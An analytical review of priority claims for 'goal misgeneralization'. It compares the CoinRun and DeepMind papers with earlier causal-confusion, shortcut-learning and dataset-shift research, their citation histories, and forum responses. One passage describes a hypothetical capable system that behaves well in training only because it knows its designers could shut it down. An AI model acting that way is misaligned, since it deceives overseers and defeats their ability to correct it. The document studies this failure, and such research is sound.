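Some of the older work did involve agents, which makes the question of priority more serious. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) studied programs that learn to act by copying an expert's recorded actions. Its example is a car with a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network that sees the dashboard can learn to brake when the light is on, which matches the recordings almost perfectly. It then fails to brake on the road, because the light comes on only after someone has braked. A network with the dashboard masked out drives better, even though it has less information.

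They reproduced this effect in five control tasks: a car that must climb out of a valley, a one-legged hopping robot and three Atari games. In one version of each task, the learner also saw the previous action, for instance as a number printed on the game screen. Learners in both versions learned to predict the expert's recorded actions almost without error. When they had to act on their own, the learners that saw the previous action either needed many more demonstrations to match the others or never matched them. In Pong, they predicted held-out expert actions better than the other learners but earned less reward.

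For a more realistic case, the researchers pointed to results that Dequan Wang and colleagues had obtained with a simulated car in the video game Grand Theft Auto V:

| Input to the driving network | Prediction error (perplexity) | Distance driven | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the car's past positions | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 | 6.49 |
| Without them | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 | 3.38 |

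The network given the car's past positions predicted the expert's actions more accurately than the network without them, but it drove worse. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) later focused on this form of the failure, in which the misleading cue is the learner's own previous action.

CoinRun fits the general idea of causal confusion, since the agent responds to something correlated with the reward instead of to the reward's cause. But a car that repeats its last action has no particular destination, and the distance and collision figures show that it drives badly. The definition of causal confusion doesn't distinguish driving badly from driving well towards the wrong goal. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, still characterized causally confused agents by low error on the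 expert's data and poor performance once deployed. A car that crashes and a car that drives smoothly to the wrong address both meet that description. The CoinRun team complained that earlier work had largely failed to separate failures of goals from failures of capability, and that complaint is fair here.

The remedy for causal confusion would also not have helped with CoinRun. De Haan and colleagues trained a network that could act on any subset of the available cues, let it try different subsets in the environment, and kept the ones that earned the most reward. This took tens of episodes for the valley car and the hopping robot. It worked because the misleading correlation held while the expert was acting but not once the learner took over. The CoinRun agent acted for itself throughout 200 million steps of training, but the correlation still held because the level generator always put the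 coin at the end of the level. On those levels, a policy that follows the coin and one that runs to the end earn the same reward, so trying both would not show which was right.

The same work does bear on DeepMind's narrower claim about shifts that an agent causes by its own behavior. de Haan and colleagues based their explanation on the way a learner's actions change the situations it meets, which they described as a widely acknowledged problem. DeepMind's claim still holds because it is only about viewing such shifts through the "lens" of goal misgeneralization, but it does not show that the mechanism in Monster Gridworld was new.

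Reinforcement learning agents also relied on misleading cues. In *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Song, Jiang and colleagues trained agents on 47 levels of the video game Sonic the Hedgehog, rewarding them for moving right. Maps of what influenced the agent highlighted the timer and scoreboard in the corner of the screen, as well as clouds and other background objects. An agent shown only the scoreboard still reached the target training reward of 5,000. It had presumably learned what to do at each moment of each level, since the game unfolds the same way every time.

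When the researchers covered the scoreboard with a black rectangle during training, agents did better on unseen levels. Average reward rose from 1,052 to 1,141 with one network design and from 1,130 to 1,250 with another, with a standard deviation of 40 between runs. They summarized the problem by saying that an agent "may mistakenly correlate reward with certain spurious features", which describes CoinRun equally well.

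The agents' behavior weakens the resemblance. The Sonic agents scored far lower on new levels because they had learned too little about handling them, not because they were pursuing a different goal. "Move right" was the intended goal in Sonic. Song and colleagues also trained a range of large image networks on 100 CoinRun levels. All of them averaged 9 or 10 points in training and between 2.5 and 6.5 on unseen levels. The unseen levels also had the coin at the end, so running right would have reached it. The low scores therefore reflect agents that could not get that far.

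Their mathematical framework excludes the moved coin as well. It represents what the agent observes as

φ_θ(s) = h(f(s), g_θ(s))

where s is the true state of the game, f extracts the features that matter in every level, g_θ adds decoration that varies from level to level, and h combines the two. Only the decoration depends on the level θ, while the game underneath stays the same. Moving the coin alters the state s itself. One could extend the framework to cover this, and others already used the concept loosely enough. *Local Feature Swapping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2022), posted three months before the ICML paper appeared, treats it as established that agents can latch onto a misleading signal correlated with progress, and that many policies may fit the same experience although few capture how the game really works. So there was a category waiting for the CoinRun agent,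 but the agents that researchers had put into it were mostly ones that broke down.

### Generalizing in an unintended direction

The best evidence against the CoinRun team's account of earlier research comes from classifiers. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars always appeared in the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new images with the same arrangement. When the shapes could appear anywhere, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned to classify them by location.

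At least three rules would have solved the training task: judging by shape, judging by location, and counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller. The researchers noted that which rule counts as the intended one is "in the eye of the beholder". The CoinRun team's mazes have much the same design, with the cheese in place of the star and the upper right corner in place of the star's usual position. The test with the yellow gem and the red line repeats this design, with color and shape as the two cues.

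Image classifiers confidently label certain abstract patterns as guitars, apparently because they respond to curves or strings wherever these occur. Geirhos and colleagues concluded from cases like this that the models had learned and generalized, but showed "a failure to generalise in the intended direction". This is very nearly the distinction that the CoinRun team said earlier work had largely missed, and it had been in print for a year when the team's preprint appeared.

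A stronger example comes from medicine. A network trained to detect pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognize almost perfectly which hospital a scan came from, for instance by a metal token visible in the image, and could then predict pneumonia reasonably well from each hospital's rate of the disease. The network had become highly skilled at something its designers did not want, and its wrong target, recognizing the hospital, was easy to name.

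Langosco Di Langosco and colleagues conceded the similarity, describing both their own result and a supervised model's use of unreliable features as "a form of competent misgeneralization". They based their claim to novelty on reinforcement learning, where they think goals can be separated more cleanly from capabilities because the reward function is distinct from the workings of the environment. An agent that handles jumps and enemies but runs past the coin shows its competence in one behavior and its error in another, whereas the X-ray network shows both in recognizing the hospital.

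DeepMind's definition excludes the X-ray network for another reason. It requires a model to be capable of the intended task, and this network had learned little about pneumonia. It is harder to say whether the stars and moons network qualifies. Its chance-level answers don't show whether it could classify by shape after a little tuning, which would have to be tested. But Shah and colleagues had already accepted the snow detector as an example, so they have little reason to exclude other classifiers that do have the relevant capability. By their broad definition, goal misgeneralization was known before 2021, at least in supervised learning.

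The shortcut researchers lacked a good example from reinforcement learning. Geirhos and colleagues offered two examples, but neither combines a correct reward with skilled pursuit of a different goal. One program learned to pause Tetris so that it would never lose, which exploits a badly chosen reward. Robots trained in simulation often did poorly in reality because they had adapted to details of the simulator, which is mostly a loss of capability.

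Geirhos and colleagues also gave a reason to distrust talk of goals. Animal psychologists have a rule, Morgan's Canon, against explaining behavior by higher mental processes when simpler ones would do. Geirhos and colleagues proposed an equivalent for machine learning, that researchers should not credit a network with a high-level ability if a shortcut explains its results. A critic could apply this rule to CoinRun and argue that "move right" is a shortcut and that calling it a goal adds nothing.

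One of the team's own measurements supports this critic. The team calculated how often an agent would miss the coin if it couldn't see the coin and hit it only by accident. Even the agents that had never trained with randomly placed coins missed less often than that. These agents must have responded to the coin to some degree, so a mixture of cues with unequal weights describes them better than a single wrong goal does.

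Yet asking where the agent was heading did reveal a mistake in the obvious shortcut account. If the wall was the misleading cue, as that account held, the agent would not have been expected to run on through the permeable wall. Shortcut researchers could have designed the same test, but it comes more naturally to someone asking what an agent is trying to reach.

### The claim to be first

In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) came very close to the CoinRun result while studying the same game. They trained an agent for about 2 billion steps, until it failed only around 1 level in 200, and then examined which objects in the image raised or lowered its estimate of success. Coins raised it, and enemies and buzzsaws generally lowered it. They traced a brief jump in the estimate, from 95 to 98 percent, to a yellowish shape in the background that the network had mistaken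 for a coin.

They also noticed the correlation that the later experiment depends on. They wrote that coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level, so the network could divide the credit between the two in many ways. If reaching the end should raise the estimate by 2 percentage points, the network could add 1 for each, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall, with much the same effect. They gave this as a reason to read their maps carefully, and they reported no test that separated the coin from the wall.

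Hilton and colleagues' agent was therefore never in a situation where it could pursue a wrong goal, and a reader of their maps might well have thought it valued coins. The CoinRun team later ran the published network on levels with the coin moved. Like the team's own agents, it ignored the coin and kept going right unless it ran into the coin by accident. Hilton and colleagues had the game, the agent and the correlation about six months before the CoinRun preprint, but the behavior became visible only when the coin was moved.

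The idea behind the experiment was older still. Langosco Di Langosco and colleagues traced public discussion of related worries to 2016 and said that two 2019 pieces, one by Hubinger and colleagues and one by Vladimir Mikulik, were perhaps the first to distinguish explicitly between the two kinds of failure. A 2018 paper by Jan Leike and colleagues had used the term "reward-result gap" for the difference between what a model is trained to optimize and what it appears to optimize. Matthew Barnett had suggested the Keys and Chests design in 2019, and Hubinger had suggested the cheese maze in 2020. The claim to the first demonstration still stands, because these earlier writers proposed ideas and experiments that the CoinRun team then carried out.

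A more direct rival is *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, a technical report that DeepMind researchers posted in March 2021, two months before the CoinRun preprint. In one experiment, the type of floor in a small T-shaped maze was correlated with the reward's location, and the researchers varied the two separately to find out which one guided an agent. The CoinRun experiment applied the same logic in a much more complex environment by moving the coin. The CoinRun team came to know of the report, as shown by a reference to it in *Understanding RL agents using generative visualization*, a set of slides by Chiswick, Braun and colleagues, including Koch, Langosco and Sharkey. The claim to be first is therefore safer for agents that play varied video games from screen images than for reinforcement learning in general.

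The statement that goal misgeneralization "has not been the focus of any previous academic work" is harder to defend, because the ICML paper itself contains a counterexample. According to its discussion of related work, Hubinger and colleagues focused in 2019 on goal misgeneralization caused by mesa-optimization, in which a trained model itself searches for ways to reach some objective. A paper about one cause of a failure is still about that failure, even if, as the team could reply, mesa-optimization is only one possible cause and their own agents need not work that way. The statement therefore holds only if it refers to goal misgeneralization in general, whatever its cause.

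## What the two papers cited and what they left out

The claim that no academic work had focused on goal misgeneralization is about other people's publications, so the works each team cited bear on it. The citations show which earlier research the teams pointed readers to and what they thought it was relevant to, but not what they had read.

The CoinRun paper's reference list changed so much between versions that a criticism of its scholarship can apply to one version but not another. The 2021 preprint explained some of the theory of dataset shift but omitted the recent papers closest to its result. The version in the ICML proceedings cited those papers but no longer explained the theory.

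### The preprint of May 2021

In the preprint, Langosco Di Langosco and colleagues explained covariate shift, concept shift and the fixed-mechanism assumption. The last means that whatever produces the correct outputs works the same way in training and in use, even if the inputs look different. Research on out-of-distribution generalization needs an assumption of this kind, because otherwise nothing a model had learned would have to remain true. In CoinRun, the fixed mechanism is the rule that touching the coin earns the reward.

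The team also cited invariant risk minimization and risk extrapolation, the two training methods for finding relations that hold across several environments. David Krueger, first author of the risk extrapolation paper, joined the team only after the preprint, so this was not a self-citation.

The preprint had 36 references, four of them to posts on the Alignment Forum, a website where alignment researchers publish and discuss ideas. It did not cite the 2009 collection on dataset shift, the shortcut-learning paper by Geirhos and colleagues, or the underspecification paper by D'Amour and colleagues. It also did not cite the paper in which Karl Cobbe and colleagues introduced Procgen, although the team adapted its games from Procgen.

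The missing shortcut-learning paper matters most because it was the work most likely to contradict the preprint's statement that there was no discussion of objective robustness failures as a separate category. Without the citation, readers were less able to check that statement. Omitting the 2009 collection mattered less, because the preprint explained the relevant concepts itself.

### What the ICML version added and dropped

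By July 2022 the team had added citations to all four of these works and to Torralba and Efros's comparison of image collections. It had also added a 2019 paper by Benjamin Recht and colleagues, who followed the original procedure to build a new test set for ImageNet, a standard image collection. Classifiers scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new test set than on the original. The team also cited a 2021 survey of generalization in deep reinforcement learning by Robert Kirk and colleagues, and Kirk commented on drafts of the team's paper.

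The last work in the table below is a 2019 paper by Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich, who tested image classifiers on photographs degraded by noise, blur and simulated weather. "Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" cited it only in a later revision. The "arXiv revision" in the table is the first version that reworded the ICML text and listed Laurent Orseau as an author.

| Work | What the team cites it for | Preprint, May 2021 | ICML, July 2022 | arXiv revision |
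|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant risk minimization | Spurious correlations; learning the true cause of reward | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Risk extrapolation | Learning the true cause of reward | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2009 dataset-shift collection | Distributions that change over time | No | Yes | Yes |
| Torralba and Efros | Training data that misrepresent the true distribution | No | Yes | Yes |
| Geirhos and colleagues | Shortcuts; why agents may favor simple proxies | No | Yes | Yes |
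| D'Amour and colleagues | Underspecification | No | Yes | Yes |
| Recht and colleagues | Sensitivity to changes in the data | No | Yes | Yes |
| Cobbe and colleagues | Source of the games; overfitting | No | Yes | Yes |
| Kirk and colleagues | Survey of generalization in reinforcement learning | No | Yes | Yes |
| Hendrycks and Dietterich | Added in a later revision | No | No | No |

The additions answer the complaint that the paper ignored the older field, but most of them contribute little to its argument. Langosco Di Langosco and colleagues put nearly all their citations of dataset-shift research in one paragraph of the related-work section, and they do not draw on that research to define goal misgeneralization or design their experiments. The main exception is the paper by Geirhos and colleagues, which they also cite when explaining why an agent might prefer a proxy that is easy to detect.

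The paragraph lists three reasons training and test data may differ: the training data may misrepresent the true distribution, the distribution may change over time, or an adversary may have altered the test data. The team cites the 2009 collection only for the second, although its editors used "dataset shift" for many kinds of difference. The moved coin best fits the first reason, since the training levels misrepresented where coins could be.

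The team's use of Geirhos and colleagues is more of a problem. The team cites them for shortcuts, then writes a few paragraphs later that earlier work on out-of-distribution robustness "has largely failed to distinguish" goal misgeneralization from capability failures. Geirhos and colleagues had drawn nearly that distinction for classifiers, but a reader who saw only the citation for shortcuts would not learn this. "Largely" allows for exceptions, and the team could have named this one.

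Hilton and colleagues receive even less attention. The team cites them in an appendix caption rather than discussing them under related work. The citation is for the observation that maps of what influences a network are hard to read, because a dangerous buzzsaw may appear to raise the network's estimate of success. A reader would not learn from this that Hilton and colleagues had studied the same game or noticed the correlation the main experiment depends on.

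The citation of Cobbe and colleagues helps show what was new. They designed Procgen to test whether agents cope with unfamiliar levels, but drew training and test levels from the same distribution. An agent could therefore do well on thousands of new CoinRun levels without revealing whether it was following the coin or running right. "Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" says explicitly that it modified these games to create test levels from a different distribution.

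The ICML version has a longer bibliography but drops the explanation of covariate and concept shift. Instead, it briefly describes the problem in reinforcement learning as earning high reward despite a shift in "the distribution of observations or the transition dynamics" (the rules by which the environment responds to an action). This wording suits agents better than the language of inputs and labels, but it does not specify whether the relation between what the agent sees and what earns reward has changed. Covariate and concept shift differ on that point, so readers have to work out for themselves how CoinRun fits the older categories.

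The ICML version goes into more detail about inverse reinforcement learning. Following Amin and Singh, the team describes two reasons why the true reward may be impossible to identify. Representational unidentifiability arises because some changes to a reward function, such as doubling every reward, don't change the best behavior. Experimental unidentifiability, the problem in CoinRun, arises when two reward functions differ in the best behavior they produce only in situations that nobody has observed. With this explanation, the team openly comes close to saying that the failure follows from a known gap in the data.

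### How the claims of novelty changed

The preprint claimed the "first explicit empirical demonstrations" of objective robustness failures. The abstract of the ICML version dropped "explicit" and claimed the first empirical demonstrations of goal misgeneralization. That paper's related work section limited the claim to deep reinforcement learning, and its closing discussion narrowed it further to the "first explicit examples" in deep reinforcement learning systems.

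These differences matter because the classifiers that Geirhos and colleagues described challenge the claim in the abstract, at least under DeepMind's broad definition, but not a claim limited to reinforcement learning. The word "explicit" also matters, because an earlier agent may well have pursued a wrong goal without its designers describing the behavior that way. Such a case would contradict a claim to the first demonstration but not a claim to the first explicit one.

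The statement that goal misgeneralization "has not been the focus of any previous academic work" first appeared in 2022. It is bolder than the preprint's remark that practitioners might generally know of such failures but had not discussed them as a category. By then the team was citing more of the older work, so one might have expected a more cautious claim.

In its discussion, the team defended treating goal misgeneralization as its own category despite that work by comparing it with failures of adversarial robustness, in which small, deliberate changes to an input cause a model to make errors. Those failures also occur on unfamiliar data, but researchers study them separately because they have distinct causes and pose distinct problems. The comparison supports having a separate category, since a subtype can deserve a name even if the larger type is well known. But it doesn't show whether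 earlier researchers had already described cases that belong in that category.

### From "robustness" to "generalization"

The arXiv revision with Orseau calls goal misgeneralization a type of out-of-distribution "generalization failure", where the ICML version said "robustness failure". The team made the same replacement throughout without changing the definition. The new word matches the paper's title and the usual name of the older field, which makes the connection to that field a little easier to see.

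In the same revision, Langosco Di Langosco and colleagues toned down some statements about their experiments. In the ICML version, they wrote that they had shown that goal misgeneralization "can be a significant issue" even when capability failures are rare, but in the revision they say only that they "showcase" it. They first reported that the behavior was consistent across ten random seeds (different starting points for training), then changed the number to "multiple". They left their claims about earlier literature unchanged, including the one about previous academic work.

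The revision also credits the source of the name more clearly. A footnote in its introduction says the team adopted "goal misgeneralization" from the DeepMind paper, listed as forthcoming. The corresponding footnote in the proceedings explains only that "goal" refers to goal-directed behavior in general. The DeepMind paper appeared on 4 October 2022, so the revision's wording probably dates from before then.

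One mistake remained after this round of editing. In both the proceedings and the revision, the team writes that learning invariant predictors across varied environments might help a model find the true cause of its reward and "increase goal misgeneralization", where only "decrease" makes sense. The mistake probably came from replacing "objective robustness", which a designer would want to increase, with "goal misgeneralization". Other remnants of the old terms support this explanation. The ICML version still uses "objective non-robustness" in one place and labels a line on a graph "fully objective nonrobust".

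A small calculation shows which direction the sentence should take. Risk extrapolation starts from the average loss R_e(θ) of a model with parameters θ in each training environment e. In its simplest form, it minimizes

Σ_e R_e(θ) + β · Var(R_e(θ))

where the variance measures how much the loss differs between environments and β sets how heavily to penalize that difference. Suppose that a designer sorts CoinRun levels into one group with the coin at the end and another with the coin in a random place, and counts the points an agent misses per level. An agent that goes to the coin misses none in either group. An agent that runs right misses none in the first group and, say, 6 in the second. Its losses add up to 6 and have a variance of 9, so its total is 6 + 9β, against 0 for the agent that goes to the coin. The method therefore favors the intended goal.

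If every training level has the coin at the end, there is no second group, so both agents score 0 and the method cannot distinguish between them. Invariant prediction could have helped with CoinRun only if the designers had already included levels with the coin elsewhere. In the team's own experiment, adding such levels greatly reduced the failure with ordinary training. The method might still be useful where these levels are very rare, because it gives the small group as much weight as the large one. The team did not test this and claimed only that the method "might" help.

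The correction and the citation of Hendrycks and Dietterich both came in a later revision, so they were added between the revision with Orseau and the last version, of 9 January 2023. The added citation does not affect the novelty claim, because a classifier that loses accuracy on blurred photographs is breaking down, and the team had never suggested that breakdowns were new.

The revision with Orseau contains an appendix that is apparently a draft the team left in by accident. In it, they call the unidentifiability of the training reward "a central problem and cause" of the failure, again using the failure's old name. This makes the older idea central to the explanation, whereas the published discussion mostly treats it as an analogy. They then assert that all reward functions become unidentifiable for systems with general intelligence and strategic awareness, but the text breaks off mid-sentence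 before they give an argument.

### Forum posts and academic papers

The CoinRun team's references don't suggest that it relied on alignment forums because it did not know the academic literature. The revision with Orseau has about 60 references, up from 36 in the preprint. Eleven of them are informal sources. Four are still Alignment Forum posts, four are other online discussions of related ideas, such as a LessWrong page on mesa-optimization, and the remaining three are a company blog post, a recorded lecture and a code repository. The other 49 or so references are papers, books and a doctoral thesis.

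About twelve of those academic works concern distribution shift, spurious features or adversarial examples, and five more concern generalization in reinforcement learning. By 2022, the team was citing about four times as many works from these fields as Alignment Forum posts.

The forum posts nevertheless influenced the team's work more than the works on dataset shift did. The team took from the posts the ideas for two of its experiments, its original name for the failure and an early version of its central distinction. The works on dataset shift mostly helped the team describe afterward where its result fit in existing research.

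This also affects how to read the claim about "previous academic work", because "academic" excludes the posts from which the team took its ideas. The team did not hide those posts, but the claim would have been plainly false without that word, so it concerns both whether and where people had discussed the failure.

### The DeepMind paper's paragraph on robustness

Shah and colleagues relate their work to the older field in one five-sentence paragraph. They call goal misgeneralization a subproblem of robustness, whether one describes robustness problems as distributional shift, underspecification or spurious correlations. They cite one work for each of the first two descriptions and refer to one of their own appendices for the third. In the rest of the paragraph, they argue that coherent failures differ from random ones and can do more harm.

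For distributional shift, they cite a section of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 survey by Dario Amodei and colleagues that many alignment researchers know. That section explains covariate shift and importance weighting, so readers who follow the citation can reach the statistical research indirectly. The CoinRun team's 2022 paper also cites the survey, but when discussing how to specify rewards.

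Shah and colleagues cite D'Amour and colleagues on underspecification once, under related work, but the idea is more important to their paper than that suggests. Their general account of misgeneralization, with its two equally good parameter settings, is very close to what D'Amour and colleagues described. Shah and colleagues present it as a "standard" framework, so they do not claim to have invented it, but they give no source for it there.

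They return to the idea when they compare goal misgeneralization with specification gaming. They write that the feedback is wrong in specification gaming, but "underspecified" in goal misgeneralization, because several goals fit it. They add that alignment researchers often call these two problems outer and inner alignment. This is a substantial concession to anyone who thinks the field renamed an existing problem, because it translates "inner alignment", which had its own literature on the forums, directly into the vocabulary of mainstream machine learning.

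Their most extreme hypothetical case is also an example of underspecification. They imagine two very capable systems, one that does what its designers intended and one that pursues another goal but knows its designers may shut it down if it misbehaves. Both behave identically in training, so even perfect feedback cannot determine which one training will produce. Unlike a classifier that relies on grass or snow, the second system has a reason to behave well during training.

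### Spurious correlations in an appendix

Shah and colleagues' appendix on spurious correlations includes a classifier that tells wolves from huskies by the snow behind them, and they were willing to describe it as having a misgeneralized goal. Their reference list also includes *Physiognomy's New Clothes*, a 2017 essay by Blaise Agüera y Arcas, Margaret Mitchell and Alexander Todorov, which they do not cite in the main text. The essay criticizes a system whose makers said it could recognize criminals from photographs of their faces. It points out that the supposed criminals were frowning more than the other people, so the system may have learned to detect expressions.

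In the main text, Shah and colleagues use spurious correlations mainly to warn that goal misgeneralization is hard to prevent, because even in image classification, a relatively simple setting, designers often omit variety from the training data that turns out to matter. For a more capable system, the features that never changed during training would include things like the absence of a pandemic or a major war.

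This is a sensible use of the older research, but the main text does not mention the snow detector or what it implies about how old the phenomenon is. A reader could therefore easily miss the example that most undermines a broad claim of novelty.

Their section on prevention cites about 14 works on robustness and generalization, compared with two in their paragraph on robustness. They suggest using more varied data and keeping track of all the functions that fit the training data, for instance by training several networks and consulting a human whenever the networks disagree. Requiring every network to agree before the system could act would be too cautious. Averaging the networks' outputs instead would make the result depend heavily on how plausible the designers thought each function was beforehand.

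Shah and colleagues also argued that their category points to remedies that the older field would not suggest. They accepted that complete robustness may be impossible, citing the "no free lunch" theorem from learning theory, which shows that no learning method succeeds on every task. But they expected the worst cases to involve a model that deceives people, and such a model must in some sense know that its behavior is unwanted. Researchers could look for that knowledge inside the network, or train other models to reveal it. A classifier that has learned the wrong feature has no such knowledge. This is a better argument for a separate name than anything in the paragraph on robustness, although it applies only to a kind of system that neither team had demonstrated.

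### Omissions that leave the novelty claims untouched

The 2022 versions of the CoinRun team's paper do not cite Shimodaira's analysis of covariate shift, the work on invariant prediction by Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, or the theory of domain adaptation that Shai Ben-David and colleagues published in 2010. The DeepMind paper's paragraph on robustness mentions none of this work.

Both Shimodaira and Peters et al. developed statistical methods, and neither studied a trained agent that pursued a wrong goal. The CoinRun team also cited later work that builds on these methods. Citing invariant risk minimization without its statistical predecessor gives readers a shortened history but still leads them to the idea.

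The missing work by Ben-David and colleagues is more interesting, because it contains a precise version of the situation that both teams described. It gives a limit on how badly a classifier h can do on test data:

ε_test(h) ≤ ε_train(h) + Δ + λ

Here ε_train(h) and ε_test(h) are the classifier's error rates on the two distributions, and λ is the combined error of the best single classifier for both. Two classifiers that the model could have learned may disagree more often on one distribution than on the other, and Δ is the largest such difference over all pairs.

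The formula is for classifiers that choose between two labels, but its reasoning applies to CoinRun by analogy. The agent's training error is low. λ is also low, because "go to the coin" works in both kinds of level. But Δ is large, because "go to the coin" and "run right" almost never disagree in training and often disagree once the coin has moved. The formula therefore doesn't guarantee low error in the levels with a moved coin. DeepMind's two parameter settings are the kind of pair that makes Δ large.

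By 2010, then, theorists could say when a model that did well in training might fail badly elsewhere, but they couldn't use this formula to tell whether it would still act competently when it failed. An agent that falls into a pit can have the same error as one that runs skillfully to the wrong place. Citing this work would have strengthened both papers' account of how goal misgeneralization becomes possible, without weakening their case for distinguishing it from a loss of capability.

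### Omissions that bear on the novelty claims

The 2022 versions of the CoinRun paper also leave out research on agents that followed the wrong cue, such as de Haan and colleagues on causal confusion and Song and colleagues on observational overfitting. Both works bear on the claim that earlier academic research had not focused on this failure, and an expert reader would think of them at once. Song and colleagues had also run experiments on CoinRun.

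Neither work refutes the claim, because the agents in both mostly performed badly. But they would have been the team's best examples of earlier work that did not separate failures of goals from failures of capability, so leaving them out weakened the team's argument as well as its account of earlier research. The survey by Kirk and colleagues points readers to research on how agents overfit, but a general reference to a survey does not identify the most closely related works.

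The main text of the DeepMind paper does not cite *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, the 2020 paper in which Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Jan Leike named shifts that an agent causes by its own behavior. One of their concerns was that a system recommending content might change its users and therefore the data it receives. The CoinRun team cites the paper, but for the separate point that a system might pursue the correct objective by unwanted means. DeepMind's claim to be first covers only the "lens", but a reader new to the subject could easily think DeepMind had also discovered this kind of shift.

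*Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, the DeepMind report with the T-shaped maze, is the omission that counts most against the claim to be first. It came out only two months before the CoinRun preprint, so the preprint's failure to cite it is easy to excuse. The 2022 versions appeared more than a year later and still do not cite it.

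## What reviewers and online readers said about novelty

ICML's reviewers were best placed to notice these omissions before publication, but the conference kept its reviews confidential in 2022. The public evidence of how early readers responded to the novelty claims comes mostly from comments on the Alignment Forum and LessWrong, a related site with a wider membership. Commenters rarely asked whether the failure was new. They were more interested in whether the examples showed agents with goals at all, and later in whether "misgeneralization" was the right word.

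### The missing reviews

ICML's web page for the paper by Langosco Di Langosco and colleagues lists robustness, inverse reinforcement learning and safety among its subject keywords. Conferences use such keywords to help match papers with reviewers, so some of the reviewers may well have known the robustness literature. The reviewers evidently thought the paper worth publishing, but they may not have checked its claim to be first, or agreed with it.

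The abstract on the web page claims the first "explicit" demonstrations of goal misgeneralization, while the one in the proceedings claims the first demonstrations. This change is poor evidence of what reviewers wanted, because authors edit abstracts for many reasons and a reviewer who doubted the paper's novelty is unlikely to have asked for a broader claim. The citations the team added after the preprint are equally poor evidence, since Krueger, Kirk or Hendrycks could have suggested them.

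There is even less record of how the other early papers were reviewed. ICML's page for the 2021 workshop abstract by Langosco di Langosco and Sharkey contains no reviews. Shah and colleagues marked the November 2022 version of the DeepMind paper as a preprint under review but did not name a venue.

Other papers that reviewers accepted soon used the term "goal misgeneralization". *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2024), a self-described position paper, used it in an argument about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could surpass people at many critical tasks. The paper was accepted by the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), which posts its reviews publicly on OpenReview, so ICLR is a better place than ICML to look for a reviewer's opinion of the term. Acceptance alone is weak evidence that reviewers considered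 the problem new, because the paper's argument would work just as well if goal misgeneralization were an old problem with a new name.

In the 2023 workshop paper *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, Dorn and colleagues called the failure "relatively new" but wrote that it often stems from underspecification, which is the older field's explanation. Their agents generally pursued a mixture of possible goals, and the researchers often could not explain why an agent favored one over another. If that is typical, an agent's "wrong goal" may be less definite than it appears in the CoinRun videos.

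### The forum thread of 2021

About four weeks after the CoinRun preprint appeared, Jack Koch (posting as jbkjr) and Langosco (2021) presented the experiments on the Alignment Forum in *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*. They repeated the claim that nobody had yet demonstrated the failure empirically.

Koch and Langosco thought the problem might already seem obvious to the forum's readers. They hoped instead to convince the wider machine learning community, "especially those who study OOD robustness". The post was therefore partly an appeal to dataset-shift researchers, though few of them had reason to read the forum.

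The thread had five comments. None disputed the claim to be first or described the result as ordinary distribution shift, and neither author replied. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, liked the videos and suggested cutting them into short clips like the one from CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which an agent learned to collect points by going in circles instead of finishing the race. That clip had made specification gaming famous partly because it was funny and easy to share.

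Rohin Shah posted a summary written for the *Alignment Newsletter*, Shah's digest of alignment research. Shah was glad that someone had "finally" run the experiments and singled out CoinRun as the clearest case of robust capabilities with a non-robust objective. To Shah, then, the result confirmed what alignment researchers had expected. For readers new to the idea, Shah recommended earlier writing from the alignment community on objective robustness, inner alignment and mesa-optimization, but not the shortcut-learning paper by Geirhos and colleagues.

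The most technical comment came from Jacob Hilton, first author of *Understanding RL Vision*, the earlier study of a CoinRun agent. Hilton could have claimed some priority but did not, and wrote that the agent was without doubt "best described as trying to get to the end of the level". Hilton's criticisms concerned the team's analysis of the network from that earlier study. The team had looked for image features that raised the network's estimate of future reward, and reported that the coin usually stopped raising the estimate once they had moved the coin.

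Hilton pointed out that there are two versions of CoinRun, with slightly different graphics. The network had trained on the original, while the team's modified levels came from the Procgen version, so the test images were further from the training data than the team may have realized. Because the team had changed both the graphics and the coin's position, some of the coin's lost influence could have come from the graphics. The main result does not have this weakness, because the team trained its own agents on Procgen levels.

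A second problem was how the team chose which of the network's internal features to examine. It selected them using the modified levels, so it might have missed a coin feature that still had some effect there, but a weaker one. Hilton suggested choosing the features on ordinary levels and then measuring their influence on the modified ones. This would also help show whether the network had failed to detect the moved coin or had detected it but assigned it less value. If the network no longer recognized the coin, it had partly lost a capability, and the failure was not purely one of goals.

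Adam Shimi, who researched goal-directedness, questioned how the team had described its agents. He suggested that the keys-and-chests agent might be following the plan "collect all the keys and then open all the chests" rather than trying to collect as many keys as possible, and asked whether it went on to open every chest when it didn't get distracted. Both descriptions predict a needless detour for spare keys, but only Shimi's includes the intended goal, pursued in an inefficient order.

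Shimi also noticed that agents died or got stuck more often as the team randomized the coin's position in more of the training levels. Shimi guessed that these agents had learned that running right was not enough, but had not become competent at anything more complicated. If so, randomizing the coin reduced goal failures but caused some capability failures, which means the two kinds of failure are not fully independent.

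Shimi also suggested that a wrong goal might be easier to correct when it is nearly as complex as the intended one. Shimi recognized that CoinRun didn't fit this idea well, since "move right" is much simpler than finding a coin, yet a few randomized levels corrected most of the behavior. The team's later maze experiments fit even less well, because heading for a corner of a maze requires navigation and so is closer in complexity to finding the cheese, but it was slower to correct. The two games also differed in how much of the test distribution the added training levels covered, so neither result settles whether the suggestion is right.

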